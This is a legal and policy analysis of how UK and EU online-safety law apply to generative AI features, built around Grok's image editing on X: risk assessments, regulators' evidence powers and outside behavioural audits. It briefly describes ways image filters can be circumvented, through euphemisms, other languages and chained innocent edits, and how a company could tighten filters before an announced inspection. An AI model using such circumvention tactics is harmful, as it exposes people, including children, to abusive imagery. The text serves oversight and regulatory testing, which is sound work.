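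The DSA requires platforms to assess a functionality before deployment if it would have a "critical impact" on systemic risks, but does not define that phrase. Grok's image editing probably meets this threshold, although the Commission has not yet ruled on the point. X could argue that Grok added little to the risk because photo editors and "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, already existed. That argument is weak because X put the tool on the same platform as both the photographs and an audience.

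A silent update, in which the company replaces the model or changes its filters without changing the interface, is harder to classify. Ofcom's guidance has no example involving a generative model. The closest is a new model inside a recommender system, which counts as a significant change because it changes what users see. A new image model can do that too, so the classification under the OSA depends on the update's effect. An update that only produces the same pictures faster is routine, but one that makes the model more likely to produce images that undress people is a significant change, because it weakens a safeguard the last assessment relied on.

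A company may not know which sort of update it has made until it tests the updated model. Training a model to follow editing instructions more closely could also unintentionally make it refuse fewer harmful requests. The practical solution is to run the same safety tests on every update before release, and to make a full assessment if the results get worse. Neither the Act nor Ofcom's guidance states this explicitly for generative models, but it is hard to see how else a company could reliably comply.

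The DSA's pre-deployment duty is less suited to silent updates because it refers to functionalities. Enabling a model to edit video for the first time would count as deploying a functionality, but changing only how often the model refuses arguably would not. The company might therefore wait until its next annual assessment to consider that change, even though the developer may change the model every few weeks.

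Ofcom had anticipated the general problem. *Lessons in online safety*, a review of 2025 by the law firm Slaughter and May, noted that the regulator would monitor whether companies adequately assessed risks before adding generative AI functions. Ofcom published its findings on the first year's assessments on 4 December 2025, three weeks before users documented Grok's images of minors.

### Ratings without evidence

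Ofcom analysed 104 records from the first year of the duties for its *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) and found "notable issues" in how companies had assessed risk. The law firm Wiggin gives some of the detail in its summary, *What can we learn*. Companies gave themselves low risk ratings without enough evidence, and Ofcom warned them not to treat missing data as proof that no harm was occurring. In 69 of the records, the company did not name the person responsible for online safety. As an example of good practice, Ofcom chose a games company that rated its risk of illegal hate speech as high even though it had moderation and user controls. It based this rating on the size of its service and the significance of reports about voice chat.

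Ofcom told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns about their risk assessments, and all of them sent revised versions or further information (Ofcom, *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design*, 2026). According to GRC Report's trade-press article *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*, Snapchat was the only one Ofcom put through formal "compliance remediation", a last chance to fix a problem before an investigation.

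Ofcom's *Snap Inc’s compliance assurances to address concerns* (2026) identifies two faults in the risk assessment by Snap, the company that runs Snapchat. Snap did not appear to have given every kind of priority illegal content an overall risk level, and the levels it did assign might not have reflected how likely the content was to appear. The second criticism required Ofcom to look beyond the document, and its *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* explains that the regulator reviewed the assessment alongside other evidence.

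Snap's first revision did not satisfy Ofcom. When Ofcom warned that it was considering enforcement, Snap's senior management assured the regulator that the company would carry out a full review. Snap then reassessed its risk levels for all the harms it had identified and submitted a new record on 1 December 2025. Ofcom saw "significant and meaningful change" and closed the case on 15 January 2026.

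Ofcom closed the Snap case without opening a formal investigation of the company's assessment or finding a breach. It said that closing the case did not mean it had taken a view on whether the new version complied with the Act. It did not publish the old or new ratings, so other companies cannot use the case to calibrate their own. In a separate case, Ofcom penalised the message board 4chan for failing to carry out a suitable and sufficient assessment, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom releases public 4chan decision under UK online safety rules*.

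### The feature missing from X's reports

X's assessments under the DSA appear to have a more basic fault. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) summarised her forthcoming study of X's three annual reports, none of which mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. She examined the legal and technical links between X and three variants of Grok, and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. The first report was probably too early to cover Grok, which X began adding in 2024, but timing does not seem to explain its omission from the later two.

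Vergnolle also found that X had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". One report called it a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that X's controls were managing the risk. A low rating might be defensible if it described the risk remaining after good controls, but X had left a tool that makes new images out of the assessment, so it could not have known whether its controls were good enough for that tool. According to Vergnolle, people used Grok to make and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X.

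In her view, X understood the protection of minors too narrowly, mostly as checking users' ages and controlling children's access to the platform. Those measures don't protect a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else uploads.

These are a researcher's conclusions about public reports. The Commission's case on Grok was still open in early December 2026, and the Commission had not decided whether X breached its duty to assess risk.

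### Known tactics and unchanged risks

The European Commission has gone further with Meta, although its findings are still preliminary. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, states that Meta did not adequately assess the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, in particular the tactics that scammers use repeatedly. One such tactic is to show AI-generated or manipulated content in which a public figure seems to have made money from an investment.

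The Commission also criticised Meta for failing to learn from experience. Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. The Commission was criticising Meta's safeguards, not accusing it of repeating the same assessment each year, but the point also applies to assessments. If a risk stays the same for four years, the company's measures are probably not working well, and its next assessment should explain why.

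The Commission wants Meta's assessments to use the best available evidence about scammers' tactics. A similar standard would be demanding for a company with an AI image tool. People had used nudification apps on photographs of women for years before the Grok scandal, so a company could hardly call this use of an image editor unforeseeable.

An assessment that covered only deliberate misuse would miss the risks in TikTok's case, which come from the ordinary operation of the product. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends more and more videos on a subject such as sadness or body image to someone who has watched a few. These preliminary findings cover both TikTok's risk assessment and its safeguards. Earlier preliminary findings, in the Commission's *Commission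 preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), faulted TikTok for not adequately assessing how features such as infinite scroll and autoplay could harm users' well-being.

TikTok rejected the February findings (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). It did so nine months before the findings about rabbit holes. Meta can now examine the Commission's file and respond in writing. The Commission could still drop or change any of these findings before its final decision.

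### A worked example

Suppose a large social network already has a chatbot with a public account. It now plans to let anyone reply to a photograph with an instruction and have the chatbot publicly post an edited version. The table sets out an assessment of this feature under the OSA. The second column gives the law, from section 9 unless another section is cited. The third gives Ofcom's guidance, which a company need not follow if it can meet the duty another way. The last column is inference about what the duty would mean for this feature.

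| Line | Required by the OSA | Ofcom's guidance | Inference for this feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change | Its effects on risk: 9(4) | Effects on other parts of the service | The model version, its filters, and every place where an edited picture can appear |
| People at risk | The user base: 9(5)(a) | People harmed who are not users | Anyone in a photograph, including children without accounts |
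| Illegal content | Each priority kind separately: 9(5)(b) | 18 kinds, plus a separate level for images of child sexual abuse | Most detail on intimate images and child abuse, then harassment, extreme pornography and fraud |
| Misuse | The different ways people use the service: 9(5)(f) | Unintended uses | Euphemisms, prompts in other languages, and several innocent-looking edits that add up to a nude |
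| Spread | How easily, quickly and widely content travels: 9(5)(b) | The effect of recommender systems | How many people see a typical edit before a moderator can remove it |
| Safeguards | How systems and design affect risk: 9(5)(h) | Evidence that existing controls work | The share of harmful requests that succeed when testers red-team the version due for launch |
| Severity | The nature and severity of harm: 9(5)(g) | Severe harm can justify a high rating even if few people suffer it | Evidence from victims, or from groups that support them |
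| Risk level | The level of each risk: 9(5)(b) to (e) | High, medium, low or negligible, with reasons | High for intimate image abuse and child abuse images, unless tests give strong reasons for a lower level |
| Measures | Proportionate steps to prevent and reduce harm: section 10 | A record of the measures taken, and of recommended ones not taken | A block on undressing real people from the first day, and a failure rate that would stop the launch |
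| Review | An up-to-date assessment: 9(3); a written record: section 23 | A named person responsible and a yearly review | Safety tests for every model update, and a rule for when the results trigger a new assessment |

A company would probably be most tempted to get the risk level wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users request 1 million edits a day and 1% of them ask the chatbot to undress somebody. If the safeguards stop 95% of those 10,000 requests, the feature still produces 500 such pictures a day. Under Ofcom's guidance, that would probably count as a substantial amount of illegal content, which normally means high risk, even though the company might think a 95% success rate justified a low rating.

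Even if the company made the safeguards a hundred times better and only five pictures a day got through, the rating could not be low, because even a few cases of such severe harm rule that out. A high rating would not prohibit the launch, but it would make launching without the most obvious precautions very hard to defend.

An assessment under the DSA would also have to cover some harm from legal pictures, because harm to civic debate is one of the DSA's systemic risks. For example, an edit that puts a politician in a bikini might be lawful in some countries, but thousands of such edits could discourage women from posting photographs or taking part in public debate.

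### Can a company choose its own scope?

Vergnolle questions how effective self-assessment can be if platforms decide arbitrarily which services to include. Ofcom's guidance gives companies some room to do this, because it makes each company responsible for identifying its distinct services and the boundaries between them. A company also chooses much of its evidence and proposes its own risk ratings, and low ratings may save it money.

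Legally, though, a company cannot exclude a risky feature just because it would prefer not to assess it, since Section 9(5) and Article 34 both set a minimum scope. Vergnolle's argument depends on this, because she maintains that X was obliged to include Grok. The objection is much stronger as a description of practice, where the company's choice stands until somebody challenges it. The Commission sent X questions about Grok in September 2025, but opened formal proceedings over the missing assessment only after the scandal.

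The UK has a similar problem. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, argued in its *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) that Ofcom appeared to have "tacitly endorsed" most platforms' risk ratings, which the charity considered far out of line with the evidence. This overstates what Ofcom's silence means, because Ofcom promised individual feedback to the companies it supervises and expressly declined to endorse even Snapchat's improved assessment. But a company that hears no objection can keep using its own rating, which affects users much as an endorsement would.

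Outsiders could check more risk assessments if companies published them. X's reports under the DSA are public, which allowed Vergnolle to discover that Grok was missing from them. Companies have not had to publish their assessments under the OSA, and *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2026) criticised the lack of transparency about what happens to them. In April, Ofcom said that some of the most widely used services would have to publish summaries later in 2026. These must cover the level of each risk and the nature and severity of the harm. A summary could meet those requirements without listing the features that the company examined, so it might not expose an omission like X's.

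Regulators could also reduce companies' discretion by naming the features they must assess. If Ofcom significantly changed its Risk Profile by adding generative AI, section 9(3) would require the affected companies to update their assessments. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the Grok case to define which related systems a platform must include. Companies would still choose their own ratings, but they could no longer justify omitting an AI tool by claiming that they had read the rules differently.

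## What evidence a regulator can demand

A risk assessment shows what a company decided to write down, and X's published reports left out Grok altogether. To find out what a company knew about an AI feature, a regulator needs its logs, test results and internal messages. Ofcom and the Commission can demand this material, and can sometimes make a company run its system while they watch. These powers are written in general terms and do not mention generative models, so some demands are much easier to justify than others.

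### Ofcom's information notices

Ofcom's evidence powers are in Part 7 of the UK's Online Safety Act. Under section 100(1), as originally passed, Ofcom can issue a legally binding demand, called an information notice, for any information it needs to exercise its online safety functions or to decide whether to exercise them. It can therefore issue a notice before it opens an investigation. Under section 102, Ofcom must explain in the notice what it wants, why, in what form and by when. It can also set repeated deadlines, so it could require the same figures every week.

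Ofcom can demand more than existing documents, because section 100(2) lets it make a company "obtain or generate information". If X had never counted how often Grok refused to undress somebody, Ofcom could make X count the refusals, as long as the underlying records existed.

Under section 103, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who can make sure it complies. If the company commits an offence by failing to answer, the manager is also guilty under section 110 unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. According to its non-binding *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025), Ofcom considers a company's record of cooperation before it asks for a name.

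Ofcom usually sends a draft notice first, so the company can point out an unclear question or an unrealistic deadline. It may skip the draft if it is worried that someone will destroy documents.

### Making a company run its system

Section 100(3) lets Ofcom watch from its own offices as a service's features and algorithms run in real time. Ofcom can also watch the company carry out a test. The section covers an image generator on a social network because the generator is a feature that relies on an algorithm.

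The power to order the test itself is less explicit. Ofcom concedes that sections 100(1) and (2) do not mention tests, and infers the power from section 100(3)(b), which refers to tests that a notice requires. The inference is convincing because the reference would otherwise have no purpose.

Ofcom's guidance describes how a test would work:

1. Ofcom sets the terms of the test in the notice, normally after discussing them with the company.
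2. It supplies a set of test data, or tells the company how to build one from its own service.
3. The company's staff run the test, preferably on a separate server so that users are not affected.
4. Ofcom may watch, probably by screen sharing on a video call.
5. The company sends in the results, usually as totals or percentages.

For Grok, the test data might be 2,000 requests to edit photographs, some worded as euphemisms or written in other languages, and the result would be the share that produced a sexualised picture. Ofcom could order the same test again to check whether a fix had worked.

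The main weakness of remote viewing is that the company knows about it in advance. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice before it watches, and it cannot operate the service itself. Altering information that a notice requires, in order to keep it from Ofcom, is an offence under section 109(5), but it is not obvious that this covers tightening a filter before a demonstration. Ofcom could address this by also demanding a record of every change made after the notice arrived. Regulators can also test a service unannounced, as ordinary users.

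### Experts, interviews and premises

Section 104 lets Ofcom commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert who investigates questions Ofcom sets. Ofcom can appoint the expert or require the company to appoint one Ofcom approves, and the company pays in either case. The company's current and former staff must help the expert, as must anyone who provides relevant services to the company.

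Once Ofcom has opened an investigation, it can use section 106 to compel individuals to answer questions. They include the company's officers and employees, as well as former ones who worked there at the relevant time. A former safety engineer who had warned against launching an image tool could therefore be an important witness.

Under Schedule 12 of the Act, *OFCOM’s powers of entry, inspection and audit* (2023), Ofcom can give seven days' notice and inspect premises that a company uses to provide its service. With 28 days' notice, it can also carry out an audit, in which it may inspect documents, watch algorithms work and see the results of live tests. The company may have to pay for the audit. To arrive without warning, Ofcom needs a warrant from a magistrate, who must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and that relevant evidence is on the premises. The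 magistrate must also find a reason for a warrant, such as urgency, an earlier refusal of access or a risk that notice would defeat the purpose of the visit. With a warrant, officials can seize equipment.

### How the Commission's powers compare

The DSA gives the Commission a similar set of powers over very large services, mostly in Articles 67 to 72.

| Power | Ofcom under the OSA | The Commission under the DSA |
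|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Sections 100 to 102: from anyone who appears to have it | Article 67: from the service, and from other businesses that may know about a suspected breach |
| Order a company to keep documents | No general power | Article 72(1) |
| Interview people | Section 106: compulsory during an investigation | Article 68: only with their consent |
| Examine algorithms | Section 100(3) and Schedule 12 | Article 72(1): access to databases and algorithms, with explanations; Article 69: access and explanations during an inspection; Article 40(3): explanations of design, logic and testing |
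| Use outside experts | Section 104: the company pays | Article 72(2): the Commission appoints them |
| Inspect premises | Schedule 12: seven days' notice without a warrant | Article 69: no notice period for the company |

The Commission's biggest advantage over Ofcom in a case about AI is its power to make a company preserve documents. Ofcom's *Statement* (2024) on its guidance, which it updated in December 2025, describes "data preservation notices", but these only concern investigations into the death of a child. In other cases, Ofcom has to demand the material itself, after which destroying it to keep it from Ofcom becomes an offence. This works less well for an old model version that Ofcom does not yet know it needs than for a document it can describe.

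Ofcom has stronger interview powers than the Commission because it can compel an engineer to explain a decision that nobody wrote down. The Commission can question staff during an inspection, but otherwise it can interview them only if they agree.

The Commission had already used several of these powers on X before the Grok scandal. In January 2025, as part of its earlier case, it asked for internal documents about X's recommender system, ordered X to preserve documents about future changes to that system, and requested access to some of X's technical interfaces.

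### What the powers cover in a generative model

The next table applies both laws to seven kinds of evidence about an AI feature. "Plainly" means the ordinary words of the law cover the demand, and "arguably" means the regulator would need to defend its reading. "Not tested" means the text could be read either way and no known demand has settled it. These are interpretations of the text, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them for a generative model. The last column assumes one company develops the model and another runs the platform.

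| Evidence | Ofcom | Commission | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of prompts and outputs | Plainly: 100(1), and 100(2)(b) for a named user | Plainly: Articles 67 and 72(1) | The platform for public posts; whichever company runs the model for private chats |
| System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation | Plainly: 100(1) | Plainly: Article 67 | Whichever company configures the feature |
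| Filter settings | Plainly: 100(1), and 100(3) to watch the filters work | Plainly: Articles 67 and 72(1) | The developer for filters on the model; the platform for filters on posts |
| Internal safety tests | Plainly: 100(1) | Plainly: Articles 67 and 40(3) | The developer for tests of the model; the platform for tests of the feature |
| Launch approvals | Plainly: 100(1), apart from legal advice | Plainly: Article 67, apart from legal advice | Each company for its own decision |
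| Training data | Arguably: 100(1), if Ofcom can show why it needs them | Arguably: Article 67, or Article 72(1) as a database | The developer |
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour | Not tested | Not tested | The developer, unless the platform runs its own copy |

The first five rows contain the most useful evidence for a duty of care. Suppose a safety test in November found that an image editor undressed people in 30% of attempts, and a manager approved the launch in December anyway. The test report and the approval would show that the company had foreseen the risk and how it responded, and a regulator would not need to understand the model's internals to use them. The system prompt and filter settings would show which precautions were in place on a given day.

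Demands for training data are harder to justify. Ofcom might want to know whether a developer trained its model on sexual images, because that would make sexualised outputs easier to foresee. It could probably learn this from a description of the data or a search by the developer, so a demand for the whole dataset would be hard to defend. The UK's data protection regulator has a more direct interest in the data. According to Ofcom, it is investigating whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully in Grok's development and use.

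Model weights are literally "information", so section 100(1) might cover them. The Commission could argue that they are also part of the "algorithms" it can access under Article 72(1). But a regulator that received a copy would need a lot of computing power to run it, and would have to rebuild the product's filters and system prompts before the model behaved as it does in the product. It would also have to protect a very valuable file from theft. Testing the model on the company's own machines would provide most of the same evidence at much less risk. Regulators have a better reason to require a company to keep the weights of an old version than to demand a copy.

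### When another company makes the model

Much of the evidence about how Grok behaves may belong to xAI rather than X. Section 100(5)(f) lets Ofcom send an information notice to anyone who appears to have information it needs, so a developer cannot refuse to answer on the ground that only the platform has safety duties.

Some of the stronger powers apply to fewer companies. Ofcom can watch systems remotely only if the recipient falls within sections 100(5)(a) to (d), which cover providers of regulated services, "ancillary services" and "access facilities" such as app stores. An ancillary service includes one that directly or indirectly "facilitates" a regulated service. A developer that runs a model for a social network arguably provides an ancillary service, but it could dispute this because the examples in Ofcom's guidance are payment services, search engines and advertising technology.

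Ofcom can compel interviews only with people who work or worked for the provider of the regulated service, and it can audit only the provider. Ignoring a notice or answering it falsely is a criminal offence only if the notice went to a service provider about its own service. If Ofcom asked xAI about X's image tool purely as a company with relevant information, xAI could face a civil penalty for refusing but not prosecution under section 109.

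A skilled person's report may be the best way around these limits. Anyone providing relevant services to the platform must give the expert reasonable assistance, and Ofcom can take enforcement action against those who don't. An expert examining Grok on X could therefore ask xAI's engineers for help even though Ofcom could not summon them to an interview.

The DSA makes a similar distinction but gives the Commission more power over a separate developer. The Commission can request information from the developer and inspect its premises. During an inspection, Article 69 lets it demand access to the developer's IT systems and algorithms, and explanations of them. Without an inspection, it has to rely for such access on its monitoring power under Article 72(1), which applies only to the very large service itself. A platform that licensed its model might be unable to provide this access unless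 its contract with the developer allowed it, so platforms would be wise to negotiate this before launch.

### What the regulators have demanded about Grok

Ofcom sent X its first legally binding requests in the week after opening the investigation in January, and sent more later. Ofcom did not say whether its questions to xAI were also information notices.

By 14 October, Ofcom had used its formal powers to collect "an extensive amount of information" for its investigation, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had not published a list of what it asked for, so outsiders could not tell whether it had seen Grok's system prompts or watched the model run. Ofcom was still gathering evidence nine months into the investigation and had not announced a provisional finding.

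The evidence revealed a problem unrelated to the reports about Grok that prompted the case. Under certain conditions, users who had not proved they were adults could see pornography that X had placed behind an age check. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then set aside the children's part of the case without making a finding. This is a good example of what evidence powers can achieve without a penalty, but it offers little evidence of how well they work on a generative model.

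To protect evidence, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It issued the order on 8 January, more than two weeks before it opened its case on the model.

### Why the public has seen so little

Several people requested Ofcom's records under the UK's freedom of information law, and Ofcom published its replies as *Freedom of Information request* (2026). In its reply of 27 January, Ofcom withheld X's answer to its first questions. Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 prohibits Ofcom from disclosing information it obtained about a business through its regulatory work, unless the business consents or an exception applies. Because this is a legal prohibition, Ofcom did not have to weigh the public interest in disclosure.

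In its reply of 4 February, Ofcom withheld the records of its urgent contact with X for the same reason. It would not say whether X had submitted its illegal content risk assessment. It confirmed that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI, and said that companies need to send it their risk assessments only if it formally asks. A regulator could therefore be unaware that a company had failed to update its assessment for a new AI feature.

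On 2 February, Ofcom refused a broader request, for all records about Grok and X since the start of December 2025, on cost grounds. It estimated that about 20 members of staff would each need at least an hour just to look for documents, while the legal limit was 18 hours of work in total. Ofcom suggested a narrower request, such as one for its correspondence with the two companies, but warned that other exemptions might then apply. Section 393 would probably have been one of them.

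Ofcom could be somewhat more open. According to its own guidance, section 393 permits disclosure when necessary for its online safety work, and the general restriction does not apply when it publishes details of enforcement action, although it must still leave out confidential information. A final decision on X could therefore reveal much more than the replies did. Ofcom has good reasons to wait, because early disclosure could be unfair to X and give it grounds to challenge the outcome. But until Ofcom publishes a decision, outside experts can't point out a question it forgot to ask, and they might never be able to if the case ended without a decision.

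### Fines for silence and for wrong answers

A service provider that fails to answer an information notice accurately faces the OSA's usual maximum fine, because accurate answers are among the "enforceable requirements" in section 131. Failing to comply can also be a crime, punishable by a fine. The maximum penalty is two years in prison for knowingly or recklessly giving false information, destroying evidence to keep it from Ofcom, or encrypting it so that Ofcom can't understand it. A named senior manager who did not take all reasonable steps to prevent these offences faces the same penalties.

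Actual fines for not answering information requests have been far smaller. On 4 September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for failing to respond to a request and £700,000 for having no age checks. In October 2025 it fined 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, for not answering two requests, one of which was for its risk assessment.

Ofcom has imposed a larger fine for inaccurate information than for not responding. In 2024, under earlier rules for video-sharing platforms, it fined TikTok £1.875 million for giving inaccurate information about its parental controls. TikTok is a much larger company, so the difference does not prove that Ofcom considers inaccuracy worse than not responding.

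In 2023, Australia's eSafety Commissioner imposed a fine of A$610,500 on X for not adequately answering questions about how the company tackled child sexual abuse material. X challenged the fine and lost in court in 2024.

Under Article 74 of the DSA, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of annual worldwide turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For some failures, such as not answering a formal decision, it can add daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone for such answers under the DSA yet. Under a similar power in merger law, it fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for misleading information about its purchase of WhatsApp.

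The DSA caps fines at 6% of turnover for breaching its main duties but at 1% for hiding evidence, so a company with very damaging safety tests might prefer to hide them and risk the smaller fine. Daily payments reduce the benefit of delay, but only if the Commission knows that something is missing. The OSA sets the same maximum fine for both kinds of failure and allows prison sentences for deliberate concealment. In theory this makes it the better deterrent, but small fines for ignoring notices weaken that effect.

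### What a company can hold back

A company has to produce a system prompt or a filter's threshold when a regulator demands it, even if it is commercially valuable. Ofcom expects companies to hand over confidential material and mark the particular words or numbers they want protected. It rarely accepts a claim that a whole document is confidential. The DSA lets a platform object to giving outside researchers data that would expose trade secrets, but gives it no equivalent right to refuse the Commission.

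Proportionality is a more serious limit. Section 100(4) requires every demand to be proportionate to the use Ofcom will make of the information. Ofcom promises in its guidance to choose the least burdensome power that will work, and to reserve remote viewing and skilled persons' reports mostly for serious or complex cases. The Grok investigation is surely both. But a demand for every prompt that UK users had ever typed would still be hard to justify if Ofcom could answer its question with a random sample of 50,000, which would also expose fewer private conversations.

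Companies can also withhold legally privileged material, which broadly means confidential legal advice and documents prepared for litigation. This could matter a great deal for launch approvals, because lawyers often help decide whether to release a risky feature. According to Ofcom's guidance, sending information to a lawyer does not by itself make it privileged, and a company that withholds something must summarise it and explain why. A regulator should therefore still be able to obtain an ordinary safety test that was copied to the legal department. A test that lawyers commissioned mainly to advise on an expected lawsuit would be harder to obtain. EU courts have refused to extend privilege to in-house lawyers in competition cases, and the Commission would probably argue for the same rule under the DSA.

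### Records that no longer exist

A regulator cannot obtain a prompt that a company never logged. The Online Safety Act (OSA) requires written records of risk assessments and safety measures, but not of every request to a chatbot. If X had kept the images Grok made but not the requests Grok refused, nobody could calculate Grok's refusal rate for December 2025. Ofcom could make X generate new figures, but these would describe the current model.

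This problem is worse for AI than for most features of a social network. A screenshot may preserve a deleted post, but a few screenshots cannot establish how likely a model was to respond in a particular way. To measure how often the December version complied with requests, a company would need to run it again with the old weights, the system prompt and filter settings of the time, and a suitable set of test prompts. The Commission's preservation order might protect some of this material, depending on whether it covers model versions as well as documents.

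Ofcom could reduce the problem by sending repeated notices. Section 102(4) allows it to demand information at set intervals, so it could ask a company for its current system prompt, filter settings and test results every month. That would burden a small company considerably, but it would be reasonable to ask of a large platform under investigation.

### Firms and servers abroad

X's provider is based in Ireland and xAI in the United States. Ofcom can demand documents held anywhere in the world and require a person abroad to attend an interview, which it may hold by video. Its powers over premises apply only in the UK, because Schedule 12 defines premises as "premises in the United Kingdom", so even a warrant would not let it enter an American data centre.

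Remote viewing fills part of this gap, since Ofcom can require it from a company with no British premises. Ofcom acknowledges in its guidance that this is probably the only way to see such a company's systems working in real time. Remote viewing still depends on the company's cooperation. 4chan, which is based in the United States, refused to pay its fine and sued Ofcom there. A company with advertisers, staff and millions of users in the UK has much more to lose by doing the same.

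Section 114 lets Ofcom share information with overseas regulators on a list that ministers maintain, though the recipient generally needs Ofcom's consent to use it for another purpose. Sharing could save an overseas regulator from having to discover a safety test that Ofcom already knows about.

### Understanding the answers

A company could comply fully with a demand for evidence and still leave the regulator unsure how well its filter works. A spreadsheet might show that the filter blocked 99.2% of harmful requests, but that figure is of little use unless the regulator knows who wrote the requests and how the company defined "harmful". A filter can block nearly all blunt requests for nudity but fail to block a request for "a transparent swimsuit".

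Under section 102(7), Ofcom can require the people who produce a document to explain it. It can also hire a skilled person, and its guidance says one reason to do so is that a subject may need skills Ofcom "may not have in-house". The Commission can also appoint outside experts, and has its own specialists at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a research body it launched in 2023.

Even with outside help, a regulator needs staff who know what to ask for. An official who requests "all safety evaluations" may receive hundreds of irrelevant files. One who requests the results of every image-editing test in the month before launch, broken down by model version and including failures, is much more likely to find out whether the company knew.

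## Testing a live AI service from outside

A regulator, researcher or journalist can run a behavioural audit, which means testing a live service from outside by using it and recording what it does. This provides evidence beyond company records and does not require the company's cooperation. The tester sees what the public sees, but only a small sample of what the model produces, so the result depends heavily on what they ask for, how often and when.

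### What a behavioural audit measures

Regulators review documents to learn what a company knew and decided. A developer's pre-release tests show how the model behaved in the lab, possibly without the filters and account rules the company added later. A behavioural audit tests the finished product on a particular day, with those filters and rules in place. It does not show why the product behaves as it does, or whether anyone at the company expected this.

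Ofcom had used this method on ordinary platform features before the Grok scandal. Its *Behavioural Audit of Online Services* (2025) examined how social media and video-sharing platforms handle sign-up, reporting and similar tasks, and found that none was using highly effective age checks at sign-up.

For its *Behavioural Audit of Online Services with Advertisement Functionalities* (2026), Ofcom researchers tested the advertising tools of seven services in October and November 2025, using fictional names and email addresses with no link to Ofcom. They recorded their screens and answered a fixed list of questions about each step, and senior colleagues checked at least 10% of the work. Ofcom acknowledged that platforms may treat new research accounts differently from those of long-standing users. It also described the results as a snapshot that could not measure how common fraudulent advertising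 was.

Unlike a sign-up screen, which usually looks the same each time someone opens it, a generative model may refuse a request and then grant it a minute later. Auditors therefore need to send many prompts and use some statistics to interpret the responses.

### What Ofcom has disclosed

Ofcom announces its account-based research in public notices. It last updated the main one, *Transparency notice* (2023), on 24 August 2026. A second, *Transparency notice* (2026), covers chatbots. Together they list five pieces of work that involve, or could involve, X or generative AI.

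| When | What Ofcom planned to test | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February and March 2026 | X, and Grok on X | The investigation of X |
| Summer 2026 | Paid programming interfaces for search and generative AI | A report on content harmful to children |
| Summer and autumn 2026 | What child accounts see on X | Research separate from the investigation |
| From summer 2026 | A small number of unnamed platforms | Compliance with section 10 of the OSA |
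| Summer to the end of 2026 | ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and the character chatbot Talkie | How chatbots respond to teenagers and adults |

Ofcom researchers were to study Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) dates the announcement to 17 February. Ofcom itself called the work "research".

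X had announced stronger limits on 14 January, so these tests could show whether the restrictions were working, but not how Grok had behaved in December.

For its summer tests, Ofcom planned to use programming interfaces, or APIs, to send queries that might produce content harmful to children. An API lets one program send requests to another, so a researcher can submit thousands of prompts automatically, which is much faster than typing them into an app. But the app may have its own filters, age settings and system prompt, so a failure through an API does not prove that a child using the app would see the same thing.

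For the section 10 checks, Ofcom said researchers would, where necessary, use accounts "not attributable to Ofcom". In the advertising audit, it had told the platforms that the work was taking place. As with remote viewing, advance notice lets the company tighten its filters first. If the company knows which accounts are the regulator's, it can also treat them more carefully than others. Both are much harder when the company cannot identify the accounts. Using unidentifiable accounts is probably the most useful of these methods for checking a safety claim, although Ofcom has not said whether any of the platforms has an AI feature.

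By early December 2026, Ofcom had not published any results from its tests of Grok or disclosed how many prompts its researchers sent, what they asked for, or how often Grok complied. The notices describe the API tests and section 10 checks only as plans, so outsiders can't tell how far either has progressed. Ofcom expects to finish the chatbot research by the end of the year and publish the findings shortly afterwards.

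In October, Ofcom disclosed a flaw in X's age checks. A test account could have revealed it, but Ofcom did not say how it found the flaw, so the case is hard to use as evidence for testing from outside.

### Counting Grok's public images

Researchers outside Ofcom produced the published figures. Grok's account on X posted its images publicly, so the researchers could collect them in bulk without sending any prompts.

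The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics published the first large count in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Bouchaud collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January, without filtering for content, and classified them with a Google AI model. In 53% of the images, someone was in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images supported these proportions. Bouchaud did not extrapolate them to all of Grok's output.

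The New York Times used a larger sample in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). According to Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

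The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate, produced the most widely quoted figures. It randomly sampled 20,000 images from the 11 days beginning on 29 December. According to Conger and colleagues, CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. CCDH then extrapolated from these counts to the full set of about 4.6 million images.

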